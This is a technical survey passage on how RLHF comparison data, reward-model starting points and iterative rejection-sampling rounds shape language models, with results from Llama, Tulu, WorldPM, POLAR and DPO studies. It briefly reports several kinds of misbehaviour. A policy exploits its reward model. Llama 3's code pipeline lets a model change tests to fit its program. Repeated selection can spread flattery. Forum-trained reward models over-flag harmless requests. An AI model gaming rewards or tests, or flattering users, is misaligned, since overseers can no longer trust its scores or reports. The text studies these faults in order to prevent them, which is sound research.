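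| Pairs used to improve the rubric | Accuracy on weaker answers | Accuracy on stronger answers | Policy's win rate, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| One pair of good answers | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| One pair of great answers | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs of great answers from varied models | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% |

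The good answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the single great pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on stronger answers is below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors. Pairs of great answers helped most where the original rubric was weakest, which fits the theory that the top of the range matters most. Variety then improved the policy further, although accuracy on stronger answers fell slightly. These results concern rubrics, which can specify a medical requirement without also rewarding the writing style of the answer that suggested it. The first experiment suggests that a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs can learn to reward that style too.

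### Comparisons for direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the choice of generator also directly affects what the policy learns. DPO is usually meant to make the preferred text more likely than before, so a strong model's answer can teach the policy something it could not have written. But if both answers are very unlikely under the policy, training may change probabilities that have little influence on what the policy writes.

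This could explain the mixed results in *InCo-DPO* (2025). A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only been through SFT improved more from comparisons of answers by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, than from comparisons of its own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through more extensive instruction tuning, improved more from comparisons of their own answers. The paper attributes the Mistral result to the larger model's higher-quality answers and the other two results to distribution shift. Olmo 3 also gained from DPO on answers by two Qwen models, so other models' answers can still help after extensive earlier training.

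The best source also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a policy's own answers were better for DPO in mathematics and programming, while other models' answers were better for creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.85% and 3.29%. When a task has a checkable answer, a policy can learn from the difference between its correct and incorrect attempts. For creative writing, its attempts may be too alike, and other models can supply styles it would rarely try. The paper proposes mixing both kinds of data. *Tulu 3* (2024), which trained an open family of models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, also mixed comparisons of its own SFT model's answers with public sets such as UltraFeedback.

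Tajwar and colleagues tested a version of DPO that repeatedly samples new answers, uses a fixed reward model to rank them, and trains on the resulting pairs. In the experiments on length, it learned faster than ordinary DPO and reached a better result when the starting model rarely produced the best answers. When the best answers were already common, all the methods performed similarly.

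## What should the reward model be trained on before it sees human comparisons?

A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons gets most of its abilities from its starting network. It can learn which answers people prefer from the comparisons, but there are far too few of them to teach it English, arithmetic or what a summary is. Developers can start from a pretrained model, an SFT model, or a model already trained on comparisons from other sources.

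A pretrained or SFT model needs a new output layer to produce scores, whereas a model already trained on comparisons has one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) starts from the SFT model, following a 2020 OpenAI summarisation project. It draws the new layer's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the network's last internal state. If those values have a typical size of 1, the first scores do too, however wide the network is. The scores are arbitrary until the layer is trained on comparisons.

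### Does starting from the SFT model help?

A reward model that starts from a pretrained model already has knowledge of language and the world. One that starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model has also been trained on requests and suitable answers, so its internal state may already reflect whether an answer does what the user asked. However, it may also inherit the SFT model's factual errors and blind spots.

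Ouyang and colleagues reported similar results from both starting points, but the fine-tuned model has been the better one in more recent tests. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a small human-labelled dataset, starting from different versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons on which guessing would score 50%.

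| Starting model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3, after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Hermes 3, after SFT and DPO | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

The starting point hardly mattered on ordinary chat. On the hard chat pairs, many of which include an answer designed to mislead, the reward model that started from a pretrained model did little better than guessing. Tulu 3 was a 3% to 5% worse starting point after its later training stages, DPO and then reinforcement learning, than after SFT.

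*RewardBench 2* also found that every fine-tuned version of Llama was a better starting point than the pretrained one, but the best was Llama Instruct, which had been trained beyond SFT. Both papers found that fine-tuning helps, but they differ on when to stop. Model family matters too. Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 chat models and found that replacing Llama with the best model of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%.

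InstructGPT's developers may have seen so little difference because they had at least 200,000 comparisons, enough to teach a reward model much of what SFT would otherwise have supplied. In experiments with the third kind of starting point, earlier training usually helps less as the number of human comparisons grows, which supports this explanation.

### Training on public votes first

Askell and colleagues proposed preference model pretraining because human comparisons are expensive and public websites contain millions of judgements that people made for other reasons. The procedure has four steps.

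The researchers first built 5.8 million ranked pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. On Stack Exchange, they scored each answer by $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the person asking had accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes and an accepted answer with 3 upvotes both score 3, so they could not form a pair. On Reddit, they paired two comments at the same point in a discussion and treated the one with more upvotes as better. On Wikipedia, they found edits that reverted suspected vandalism and treated the restored text as better than the text it replaced.

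Second, they split each ranked pair into two binary ones. If text A ranked above text B, the model was trained to score A higher when it was labelled "GOOD" than when it was labelled "BAD", and the reverse for B.

Third, they trained a pretrained language model on these pairs for one epoch, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{RM}} + L_{\text{LM}}(\text{better text})$$

The first term is the usual comparison loss, and the second is the next-token loss on the better text of each pair. Both terms were necessary. With the comparison loss alone, the stage helped when very few target comparisons followed, but with more of them the model did worse than one trained without the stage. The researchers suspect that the model had learned trivial signs of quality, such as length, and that predicting the text forced it to learn more about the language.

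Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the comparisons they cared about, using a tenth of the previous learning rate.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) tested an extra stage of training, on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, before fine-tuning reward models on a target dataset. The models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the seven target datasets were people's choices between summaries, a test of common sense and five sets of ethical judgements. When models were fine-tuned on only 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly improved the accuracy of those above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. Only the summary dataset resembles the comparisons used in RLHF, and the experiments measured the reward models' accuracy without training policies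 on them.

Bai and colleagues then used the method for Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant in 2022. They trained their reward models first with ordinary pretraining, then on the mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia pairs, and finally on crowdworkers' comparisons. They did not train the policy on those pairs, but started it from a context-distilled model.

### Why did binary data work better?

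Training a reward model first on binary pairs gave 5% higher accuracy than training it on ranked pairs after fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, and 2% higher after 5,000. One would expect ranked pairs to work better, because a reward model has to rank answers, and Askell and colleagues write that the result surprised some of them.

The paper's explanation is that ranked data teaches the model a detailed order, which it must then unlearn if the final comparisons follow a different one. Binary data teaches a less rigid scale because both sides of a pair contain the same text and only the label changes. The model learns whether a text counts as good without having to rank good texts against each other.

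The researchers tested this with 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. Some models first learned a version of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 swaps, then trained on the true order. The more swaps there were, the more examples the models needed, and starting with the 640-swap version was worse than having no earlier training. A binary version, which taught only whether a symbol belonged in the top half, did about as well as the version with 40 swaps. Binary data is therefore a safer choice when the public's order may differ from the labelers' order. If the two orders were nearly the same, ranked data should work better.

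### Fifteen million pairs

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more data and a somewhat larger model. The Qwen team at Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. They compared the two answers in each pair directly, without "GOOD" and "BAD" labels, so their work doesn't show whether binary data keeps its advantage at this scale.

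They then fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three sets of comparisons, and did the same with a copy that had not been trained on the forum data. Each cell shows accuracy without the forum stage, then with it, corrected for length and formatting.

| Test | HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | RLHFlow, about 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices between chatbots | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
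| Right and wrong mathematics answers | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Right and wrong programs | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Well-written answers with hidden faults | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

In mathematics, a reward model trained on 7,000 comparisons after the forum stage did better than one trained on 100,000 without it. This suggests that free forum votes can replace a good deal of paid labelling, though the datasets also differ in quality, so the result doesn't show exactly how much. The forum stage improved predictions of what users like by much less, one or two points.

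The forum data helped least on matters of taste, which limits the method's value for RLHF. Developers need a learned reward model most for these matters, because programs can often check mathematics and code. During the forum stage, more data steadily improved the detection of faulty answers but did not improve the prediction of subjective preferences at any model size. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective questions depends more on better annotation than on more pretraining data.

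The developers' test with reinforcement learning is more encouraging. They trained two reward models on the same in-house comparisons, but only one had first been through the forum stage. They then used each to train QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the forum-stage reward model scored 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 73.5 for the other policy, and 64.5 on programming, compared with 56.6. On AlpacaEval, a public test of user preference, the two scored almost the same (91.0 and 90.9). The writing result suggests that the forum stage can help with matters of taste after all, though the benchmark was the developers' own.

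### Pretraining without any votes

A reward model can also train on a huge set of comparisons that involve no judgement of quality. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced POLAR, which first learns to recognise whether the same model wrote two answers. For a prompt $x$, one model writes answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and another writes $b_1$. Training minimises

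$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b_1)\big)$$

At this stage, the reward model scores two answers together and should give a higher score when they come from the same model. Since the source of each answer is already recorded, this training needs no human labels and can use as many samples as the developer can generate. In trials with models of up to 1 billion parameters, the loss fell predictably with size, by about 9% for each tenfold increase.

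Afterwards, people rank three answers from a single model, and the best one becomes a reference. The reward model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst. During reinforcement learning, a person or a strong model must supply a reference answer for each prompt, and the reward model scores the policy's answers by their similarity to it.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning without the first stage. They also trained an ordinary reward model on the same human rankings, without references. They used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 model, which had averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training.

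| Reward model | Policy's average, 1.8B reward model | Policy's average, 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Without the first stage | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Without the first stage or references | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The first stage therefore added 2.4 to 3.2 points, and the references added another 1.0 to 1.9. SFT on the reference answers left the policy's score unchanged at 56.4, so the gain did not come simply from having good answers to copy. Dou and colleagues also found that reward models without the first stage were competitive at predicting human preferences but produced noticeably worse policies. The accuracy scores from Llama and WorldPM may therefore be a poor guide to how much the reward model's starting point affects the policy.

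### Warming up a reward model that writes its judgement

Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. Reinforcement learning can train them to reach the right verdict, but only if the training code can read their output. Developers therefore usually begin with SFT on written judgements.

In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a model to judge whether a text matches a particular person's style. They took a sample of someone's writing and paired a matching text, such as another piece by the same author, with one that did not match, such as a piece by somebody else. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then compared both texts with the sample and scored each. They discarded judgements that scored the non-matching text higher and fine-tuned Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the rest.

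In the reinforcement learning that followed, a judgement earned −1 if its format was invalid, 1 if it scored the matching text higher, and 0 otherwise. Without a warm-up, a model that never produced the right format would be stuck at −1, like the search agent with malformed queries. The finished models outperformed others of similar size and matched much larger ones, but that result reflects the whole procedure, not just the warm-up.

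Filtering out judgements with wrong verdicts does not guarantee that the remaining ones are soundly reasoned. Suppose the larger model can tell the texts apart in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so 80% of its judgements will pass the filter. A quarter of those will contain reasons invented to support a guess, and SFT will teach the smaller model to write such reasons.

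### Whose tastes does the reward model start with?

Some forums are much better sources of training data than others. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. The Stack Exchange copy predicted chatbot users' choices 62.8% of the time, the Quora copy 60.2% and the Reddit copy 55.1%. Banerjee and colleagues also got poor results with Reddit scores. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone did as well as the full mixture (62.9%), so the voters' standards seem to matter more than the topics they discuss.

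Even good forum data encourages reward models to rely on shortcuts such as answer length. Early in training, WorldPM was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. More data steadily improved the second figure without lowering the first, but the models' predictions still depended on length more than the voters' choices did. The forum stage also made the models more likely to treat harmless requests as harmful if they sounded harmful, which would be a serious flaw in an assistant.

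Fine-tuning on human comparisons can correct a reward model's bias toward long answers only if the generator's answers vary in length. The reward model is most likely to keep the preferences it learned from the forum data when there are few human comparisons, which is also when training on forum data helps most.

The reward model would start with biases even without the forum data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used reward models built on Llama and Gemma to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to the same prompts. The two families systematically rewarded different values, and the same differences appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to those tokens. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of comparison data. POLAR and PersRM-R1 avoid forum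 votes but learn from text written by other language models, which have their own biases.

For most projects with only a few thousand comparisons, an SFT model is a sensible default starting point, and adding a stage of training on forum data is worth trying if the reward model is large. To check whether the reward model has carried over preferences from earlier training, the developer can change only one trait of an answer, such as its length, and see whether the score changes more than labelers think it should.

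## What changes when a reward model picks the training answers in later rounds?

After training a reward model, a developer can use it to choose the answers for the next fine-tuning stage. The current model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes on the best. People then compare answers from the new model, and the developer uses those comparisons to train the next reward model. From the second round on, each fine-tuning stage therefore falls between two reward models.

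Menick and colleagues ran an early version of this loop to build GopherCite, but people still chose the fine-tuning answers. In each round, the team sampled answers from their best current models, collected ratings, trained an SFT model and a reward model, and then ran reinforcement learning. They completed four rounds on questions with short answers and two more on questions that need longer explanations. The ratings accumulated across rounds, and the reward model's training set reached 33,242 pairs. In describing the SFT stage, they mention only approved answers from the original prompted Gopher, so later ratings may have improved the reward model more than the SFT model.

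Human approval requires at least one judgement per candidate, while a reward model needs only some computation to score any number of them. However, a mistake in the reward model then affects the choice of answer for every prompt. Lambert notes that developers have published little about how they choose the prompts and the reward model for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or where they place this stage among the others. He also warns that reusing the prompts from the first SFT stage can cause some overfitting.

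### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

*Llama 2* (2023), one of the fuller accounts, reports that Meta first fine-tuned the model on 27,540 demonstrations. The model's answers were then often as good as those people had written, so Meta moved its annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons and collected more than a million. People compared two answers from different versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures.

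The developers then trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For each prompt, the latest 70-billion-parameter model generated $K$ answers, and the best reward model available at the time picked one as the training target. The developers don't give a single value for $K$, but they plot the highest reward among up to 100 samples. They trained smaller models on the large model's selected answers instead of the smaller models' own. The early versions used only this method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Later, the developers also applied reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation to the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

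Each new version wrote different answers from the last, and a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. The developers therefore collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before training the next. They also had to adjust the sampling temperature as training progressed. Higher temperatures make the candidates more varied, and for a version that had been through RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 candidates was between 1.2 and 1.3.

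Up to V3, each version learned only from answers by the version before it. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. From then on, the developers also included the best answers from all earlier versions in the training data. They report that this fixed the rhyming problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

The developers also say that each version started from the base model. If so, V2 could influence V3 only through the selected answers, not through its weights. V2 may already have rhymed less well, or the reward model may have selected poems for other qualities. In either case, the training set would have contained too few good rhymes, and bringing back V1's best poems would have helped. The developers did not establish the cause, but the episode suggests that later versions can lose an ability that is missing from the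 selected answers, even when every round starts from the same weights.

### Six rounds of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of a similar procedure. In each round, Meta's developers trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. For each prompt, the best model from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill, wrote 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model selected the best answer. The developers fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers, along with a large amount of other synthetic data and a little human-curated data. They then ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, because those best matched what the current model would write.

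Annotators compared answers from two models and sometimes edited the preferred one to improve it. An edited answer ranked above both originals, so the reward model could learn from answers better than those the models had written.

Even with the reward model choosing answers, the data selected in early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so the developers wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. They also scored examples with both the reward model and a Llama 3 model. The two methods often disagreed, and the developers kept an example if either rated it highly. This found the most good examples on their internal tests, although it also lets through answers that only one method has overrated.

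For code, the Llama 3 developers used an earlier version of the model to check each answer's correctness and style, and at first kept only answers that passed on both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this strict filter removed too many difficult prompts. The developers recovered the lost performance by having answers to the hardest prompts revised until they passed.

Selection matters most when a model trains on its own answers. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved when they trained on code written by a stronger model, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not improve when it trained on its own code, and sometimes got worse. This fits the calculation for approved answers, in which the model's probabilities stay the same if the filter approves every answer at the same rate. The developers then ran the programs and gave the model its errors to fix, which produced about a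 million coding dialogues. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Running the programs was not an entirely independent check, because the model also wrote the tests and could change a test to fit its program.

### Alternating selection with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1's training alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After the cold start and a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning, the developers sampled answers from the improved model, selected the good ones and fine-tuned again. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the data for this second fine-tuning stage as a mixture of newly selected reasoning answers and existing SFT data, often about 800,000 examples in all. The selected answers preserve what the model learned in reinforcement learning, and the existing data extends it to tasks that the earlier reinforcement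 learning did not cover. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general requests.

ByteDance's developers repeated a similar cycle four times for an image-and-text model. They had noticed that a stronger SFT model led to a stronger final model. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the first SFT model learned from a small set of low-quality reasoning examples. After each stage of reinforcement learning, the developers gave the newest model additional difficult prompts and added its correct answers to the data for the next SFT model. They used hand-written filters to remove endless repetition and needlessly long reasoning, and they report steady improvement over the four rounds.

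The same checking programs rewarded answers during reinforcement learning and selected them for fine-tuning. If a program accepts a wrong answer, reinforcement learning makes that kind of answer more common, and the next SFT model then learns to produce it.

### Continue from the last model, or start again?

For each new round, a developer can keep training the last round's model or train an earlier checkpoint on the improved data. Tencent's developers returned to the pretrained checkpoint for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents. They first used SFT and reinforcement learning to produce a model that could reason well, then used it only to generate answers, four for each question. They kept the answers that were correct and well reasoned, and favoured questions on which the answers agreed. They then fine-tuned the pretrained checkpoint on the resulting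 set of about a million examples, together with ordinary question-and-answer data, and followed this with another stage of reinforcement learning.

They restarted because a model at the end of reinforcement learning writes a narrow range of answers, and further fine-tuning would have preserved that. In the idealised calculation, a model that fits the selected answers perfectly ends up with the same probabilities whatever its starting weights. In practice, fine-tuning also changes how a model responds to prompts outside the training set. These side effects can build up if each round continues from the last, and restarting discards them.

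In direct comparisons, restarting from the base model in every round has mostly worked better than continuing from the previous round's model. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, trained Google's PaLM 2 models on their own correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Restarting gave about the same performance on the training tasks but much better performance on other tasks. Performance improved little after the first couple of rounds, and the researchers suggest overfitting on a small set of problems as a possible cause.

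Two models in *ReST-MCTS* (2024) continued from the previous round instead. In the second round, both gained about 3 points in mathematics, but one lost 1.5 points on a science benchmark and the other lost 2.6 on a set of difficult Chinese exam questions. Each loss is only three or four questions, so these results are only weak evidence of forgetting.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested personalised writing, which is closer to the open-ended tasks of RLHF. A model that started from an SFT checkpoint did worse on every task than one that started from the base checkpoint, averaging 96% of its performance. The researchers suggest that the base model was freer to learn new ways of reasoning.

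The most direct test with repeated reward modelling comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter model, with a reward model of 70 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labelers. The researchers set the policy's starting weights for round $k$ with

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

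Each round continues from the end of the last one when $\eta = 1$ and restarts from the SFT model when $\eta = 0$. With values in between, the round starts from an average of the two models' weights.

Restarting the policy was the most reliable choice. The policy that continued without restarting exploited the reward model in the early rounds and never recovered. Its average score from the simulated labeler stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, while a policy that restarted with the same kind of comparison data improved in every round. Averaging the weights improved scores steadily, especially with a larger reward model, but did not fix the worst runs.

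Wolf and colleagues used tiny models, trained them with reinforcement learning in each round rather than fine-tuning on selected answers, and restarted from the SFT model rather than the pretrained one. Their results still support the conclusion of the other comparisons that returning to an earlier checkpoint is the safer default. Restarting requires more training per round, since the model must learn everything from the data again. Llama 3's largest models needed 8,500 to 9,000 fine-tuning steps.

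### How selection errors build up

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers open with empty flattery, and that the reward model always scores these above the rest. For the serendipity prompt, such an answer might praise the user's choice of word before giving the sentence. If the model writes 10 answers per prompt, a flattering one will win whenever at least one appears. Fine-tuning on the winners and repeating the process with the same reward model gives a share of

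$$1-(1-q)^{K^k}$$

Here $q$ is the original share of flattering answers, $K$ is the number of candidates per prompt, and $k$ is the number of rounds. The formula applies when the model fits the selected answers perfectly. Three rounds of choosing the best of 10 are then equivalent to one round of choosing the best of 1,000 from the original model.

| Rounds completed | Equivalent number of original candidates | Answers with flattery | Pairs in which only one answer has it |
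|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 100 | 63% | 46% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.009% |

A restart would not prevent this, because the flattery is in the training answers. A real reward model would rarely favour one trait so absolutely, and a weaker bias would spread more slowly.

Random mistakes are less dangerous because they favour different traits from one prompt to the next. They mainly waste effort, and they become more common as the candidates get closer in quality. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with people 80.7% of the time when they judged one answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time, little better than guessing, when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. A strong model's 10 to 30 candidates may include many answers that close in quality.

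Selection also makes the chosen answers' scores overstate their quality. Suppose an answer's true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. The reward model would then order 75% of random pairs correctly. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers would raise the average score by about 2.2 standard deviations of true quality, but true quality itself by only 1.1. The other half of the gain in score would come from errors that raised the chosen answers' scores.

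Reward-model scores are therefore likely to rise faster than human ratings. If the scores keep rising while people's ratings level off or fall, the reward model is probably selecting answers that it overrates. *Llama 2* compares its final chat model with ChatGPT using three kinds of judge. The developers' reward models preferred the Llama 2 model by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 preferred it more than 60% of the time. In a separate human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts differed, so these figures can't show how much of the gap came from errors in selection.

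The developers had anticipated the problem, so they also scored each version with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons. They saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging, and suggested that updating the chat model in successive rounds might have helped prevent this.

A fall in output diversity is harder to interpret, because selecting the best answer narrows a model's output even when every choice is right. The Llama 2 developers sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts and measured how much the wording overlapped. After RLHF, answers to factual prompts became much more alike, while answers to creative prompts kept more of their variety. This is roughly what a user would want, since variety is more useful in a poem than in the name of a capital city. A drop in variety on creative prompts would be more worrying, particularly if people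 also rated the answers lower.

### What fresh comparisons can correct

New comparisons are most useful before nearly all the answers share an error. In the flattery example, only 2% of the first round's pairs contain one flattering answer and one plain one. After one round of selection, 17% do, so labelers have far more chances to show that they dislike flattery. A reward model trained on their choices could then select against it. After three rounds, only about one pair in 11,600 would contain both kinds of answer.

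Answers from other models can bring back the missing alternatives. During the next round of annotation, the Llama 2 developers sampled answers from both the new model and the previous one, which added variety to the comparisons and helped them check that the new model was no worse. Llama 3's annotators likewise compared answers from models trained on different data.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. The pooled set was also larger, since each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. A sample from all rounds that was no larger than the newest set did only slightly better than the newest set, so most of the benefit seems to have come from having more comparisons. Improvement slowed after three rounds for most methods, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after four.

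In that simulation, the same model provided the labels and judged the final policies, so the labels could not be systematically wrong by the researchers' own measure. Human labelers can make systematic errors, and further rounds don't correct them because they only make the selected answers fit the labelers' judgements more closely. The labelers who preferred GPT-2's copied summaries would have kept preferring them in every new batch, and each reward model would have learned the same preference. Correcting such an error takes different instructions or more careful labelers.

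## Can fine-tuning on preferred answers replace the reward model and reinforcement learning?

The simplest way to use answers that people have picked as good is to train on them directly. Fine-tuning needs only one model and one loss, whereas reinforcement learning needs several models at once. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues ran five together and trained only the top layers of each to save memory. Ouyang and colleagues report that training InstructGPT's largest policy took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 4.9 for the SFT model of the same size. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.) Both figures are small compared with the 3,640 for pretraining, so the stronger argument for fine-tuning is that less can go wrong.

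Mukobi and colleagues tried many training settings on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. The loss exploded in 37% of their reinforcement learning runs, and the reward rose in only 15%. With SuperHF, their method of repeatedly fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples, the loss never exploded and the reward rose in 85% of runs. These shares depend on which settings they tried, but others have had similar trouble. Rafailov and colleagues tested a public dialogue model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, and found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat a pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter model.

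A developer can avoid reinforcement learning in two ways. One is to fine-tune directly on the answers that people preferred, which also removes the reward model. The other is to keep a reward model, or a program that checks answers, and use it to select the language model's own samples for fine-tuning. The evidence is much better for the second.

### Training directly on what people preferred

The best-known comparison is from InstructGPT. On prompts from customers who had contributed no training data, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter policy's answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time. Labelers who had not worked on the training data ranked the models similarly. However, the SFT model had learned from demonstrations, while the policy also benefited from a separate set of comparisons. The result shows that adding comparisons and reinforcement learning together greatly improved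 on demonstrations, but it does not show how well a model fine-tuned on the top-ranked answers would have done.

Sparrow's developers came closer to testing this, because they fine-tuned on replies from the same rating tasks that trained their reward models. Raters chose the reply they preferred from those of the model under test and two prompted models, one that always searched the web and one that never did. In a separate test, people tried to make each model break a rule. Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the model break rules less often than the prompted models did. The policy did best on both tests when reward models chose the best of eight candidate replies. With this selection, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations.

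Raters also judged whether replies that cited evidence were plausible and supported by it:

| Model | With little or no selection | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 70% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred replies | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% | 78% |

The first column slightly favours the policy, which chose between two candidates while the other models had one. With eight candidates, the fine-tuned model came within two points of the policy, a difference within the margin of error. But selecting among candidates requires the reward models that direct fine-tuning was meant to replace. The policy also started from the fine-tuned model, so Sparrow's results show what reinforcement learning added to fine-tuning on preferred replies.

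Reinforcement learning was not automatically safer. When Glaese and colleagues rewarded a policy only for replies that people would prefer, it broke more rules, so they had to add a reward for following the rules and train on adversarial conversations. For the fine-tuned model, they had filtered out rule-breaking dialogues. Both methods therefore needed a judgement about rules that was separate from people's preferences.

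GopherCite showed a similar pattern. The policy did better when each model gave a single answer, but the SFT model was slightly ahead on short factual questions when a reward model picked the best of 64. People also compared the selected answers with reference answers written or marked by humans. On the short questions, they preferred the SFT model's answers 49.5% of the time and the policy's 44.1%. On longer explanations, the figures were 41.7% and 42.9%. The margins of error were 7 to 8 points, so neither model was clearly better.

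GopherCite's developers suggested that reinforcement learning had made the policy's answers less varied, so choosing among 64 of them helped less. They also pointed out that reinforcement learning had used a larger share of questions needing long explanations, which could explain the weaker results on questions needing short answers without any general fault in the method. Even if selection makes the SFT model just as good as the policy, the system must write and score dozens of answers to every question, while the policy needs most of its extra computation during training.

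### The Preferred-FT baseline

Rafailov and colleagues used fine-tuning on preferred answers, which they called Preferred-FT, as a baseline for DPO. In their summarisation experiment, Preferred-FT, DPO and PPO all started from the same SFT model, which had learned from human-written summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. Preferred-FT was not significantly better than the SFT model it started from.

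Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. They preferred the original SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4, so GPT-4's judgments may overstate how much PPO improved the SFT model. The human evaluation did not include Preferred-FT.

Fine-tuning on the winners of pairs has little room to improve a model. Suppose that labelers pick the better of two answers with probability $a$, however close the two are in quality. A model that learned to reproduce the winners perfectly would then write a better answer than the original model with probability

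$$\frac{2}{3}a + \frac{1}{3}(1-a) = \frac{1+a}{3}$$

The better of two random answers beats a third two-thirds of the time, and the worse one beats it a third of the time. At $a = 0.8$, the new model would be better in 60% of comparisons. A judge who was also right 80% of the time would record a win rate of only 56%, which a small test could easily miss. Collecting more pairs would help the model fit the winners but would not raise the 60% limit.

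DPO used the same fixed comparisons as Preferred-FT, without drawing new samples or training a separate reward model, so its advantage over Preferred-FT can't come from either of those. The main difference was that DPO also learned from the rejected summaries, so training could keep moving the model away from what people disliked. But rejected answers need careful handling, because the model could degenerate when the researchers removed the weighting that makes DPO concentrate on pairs it currently ranks wrongly.

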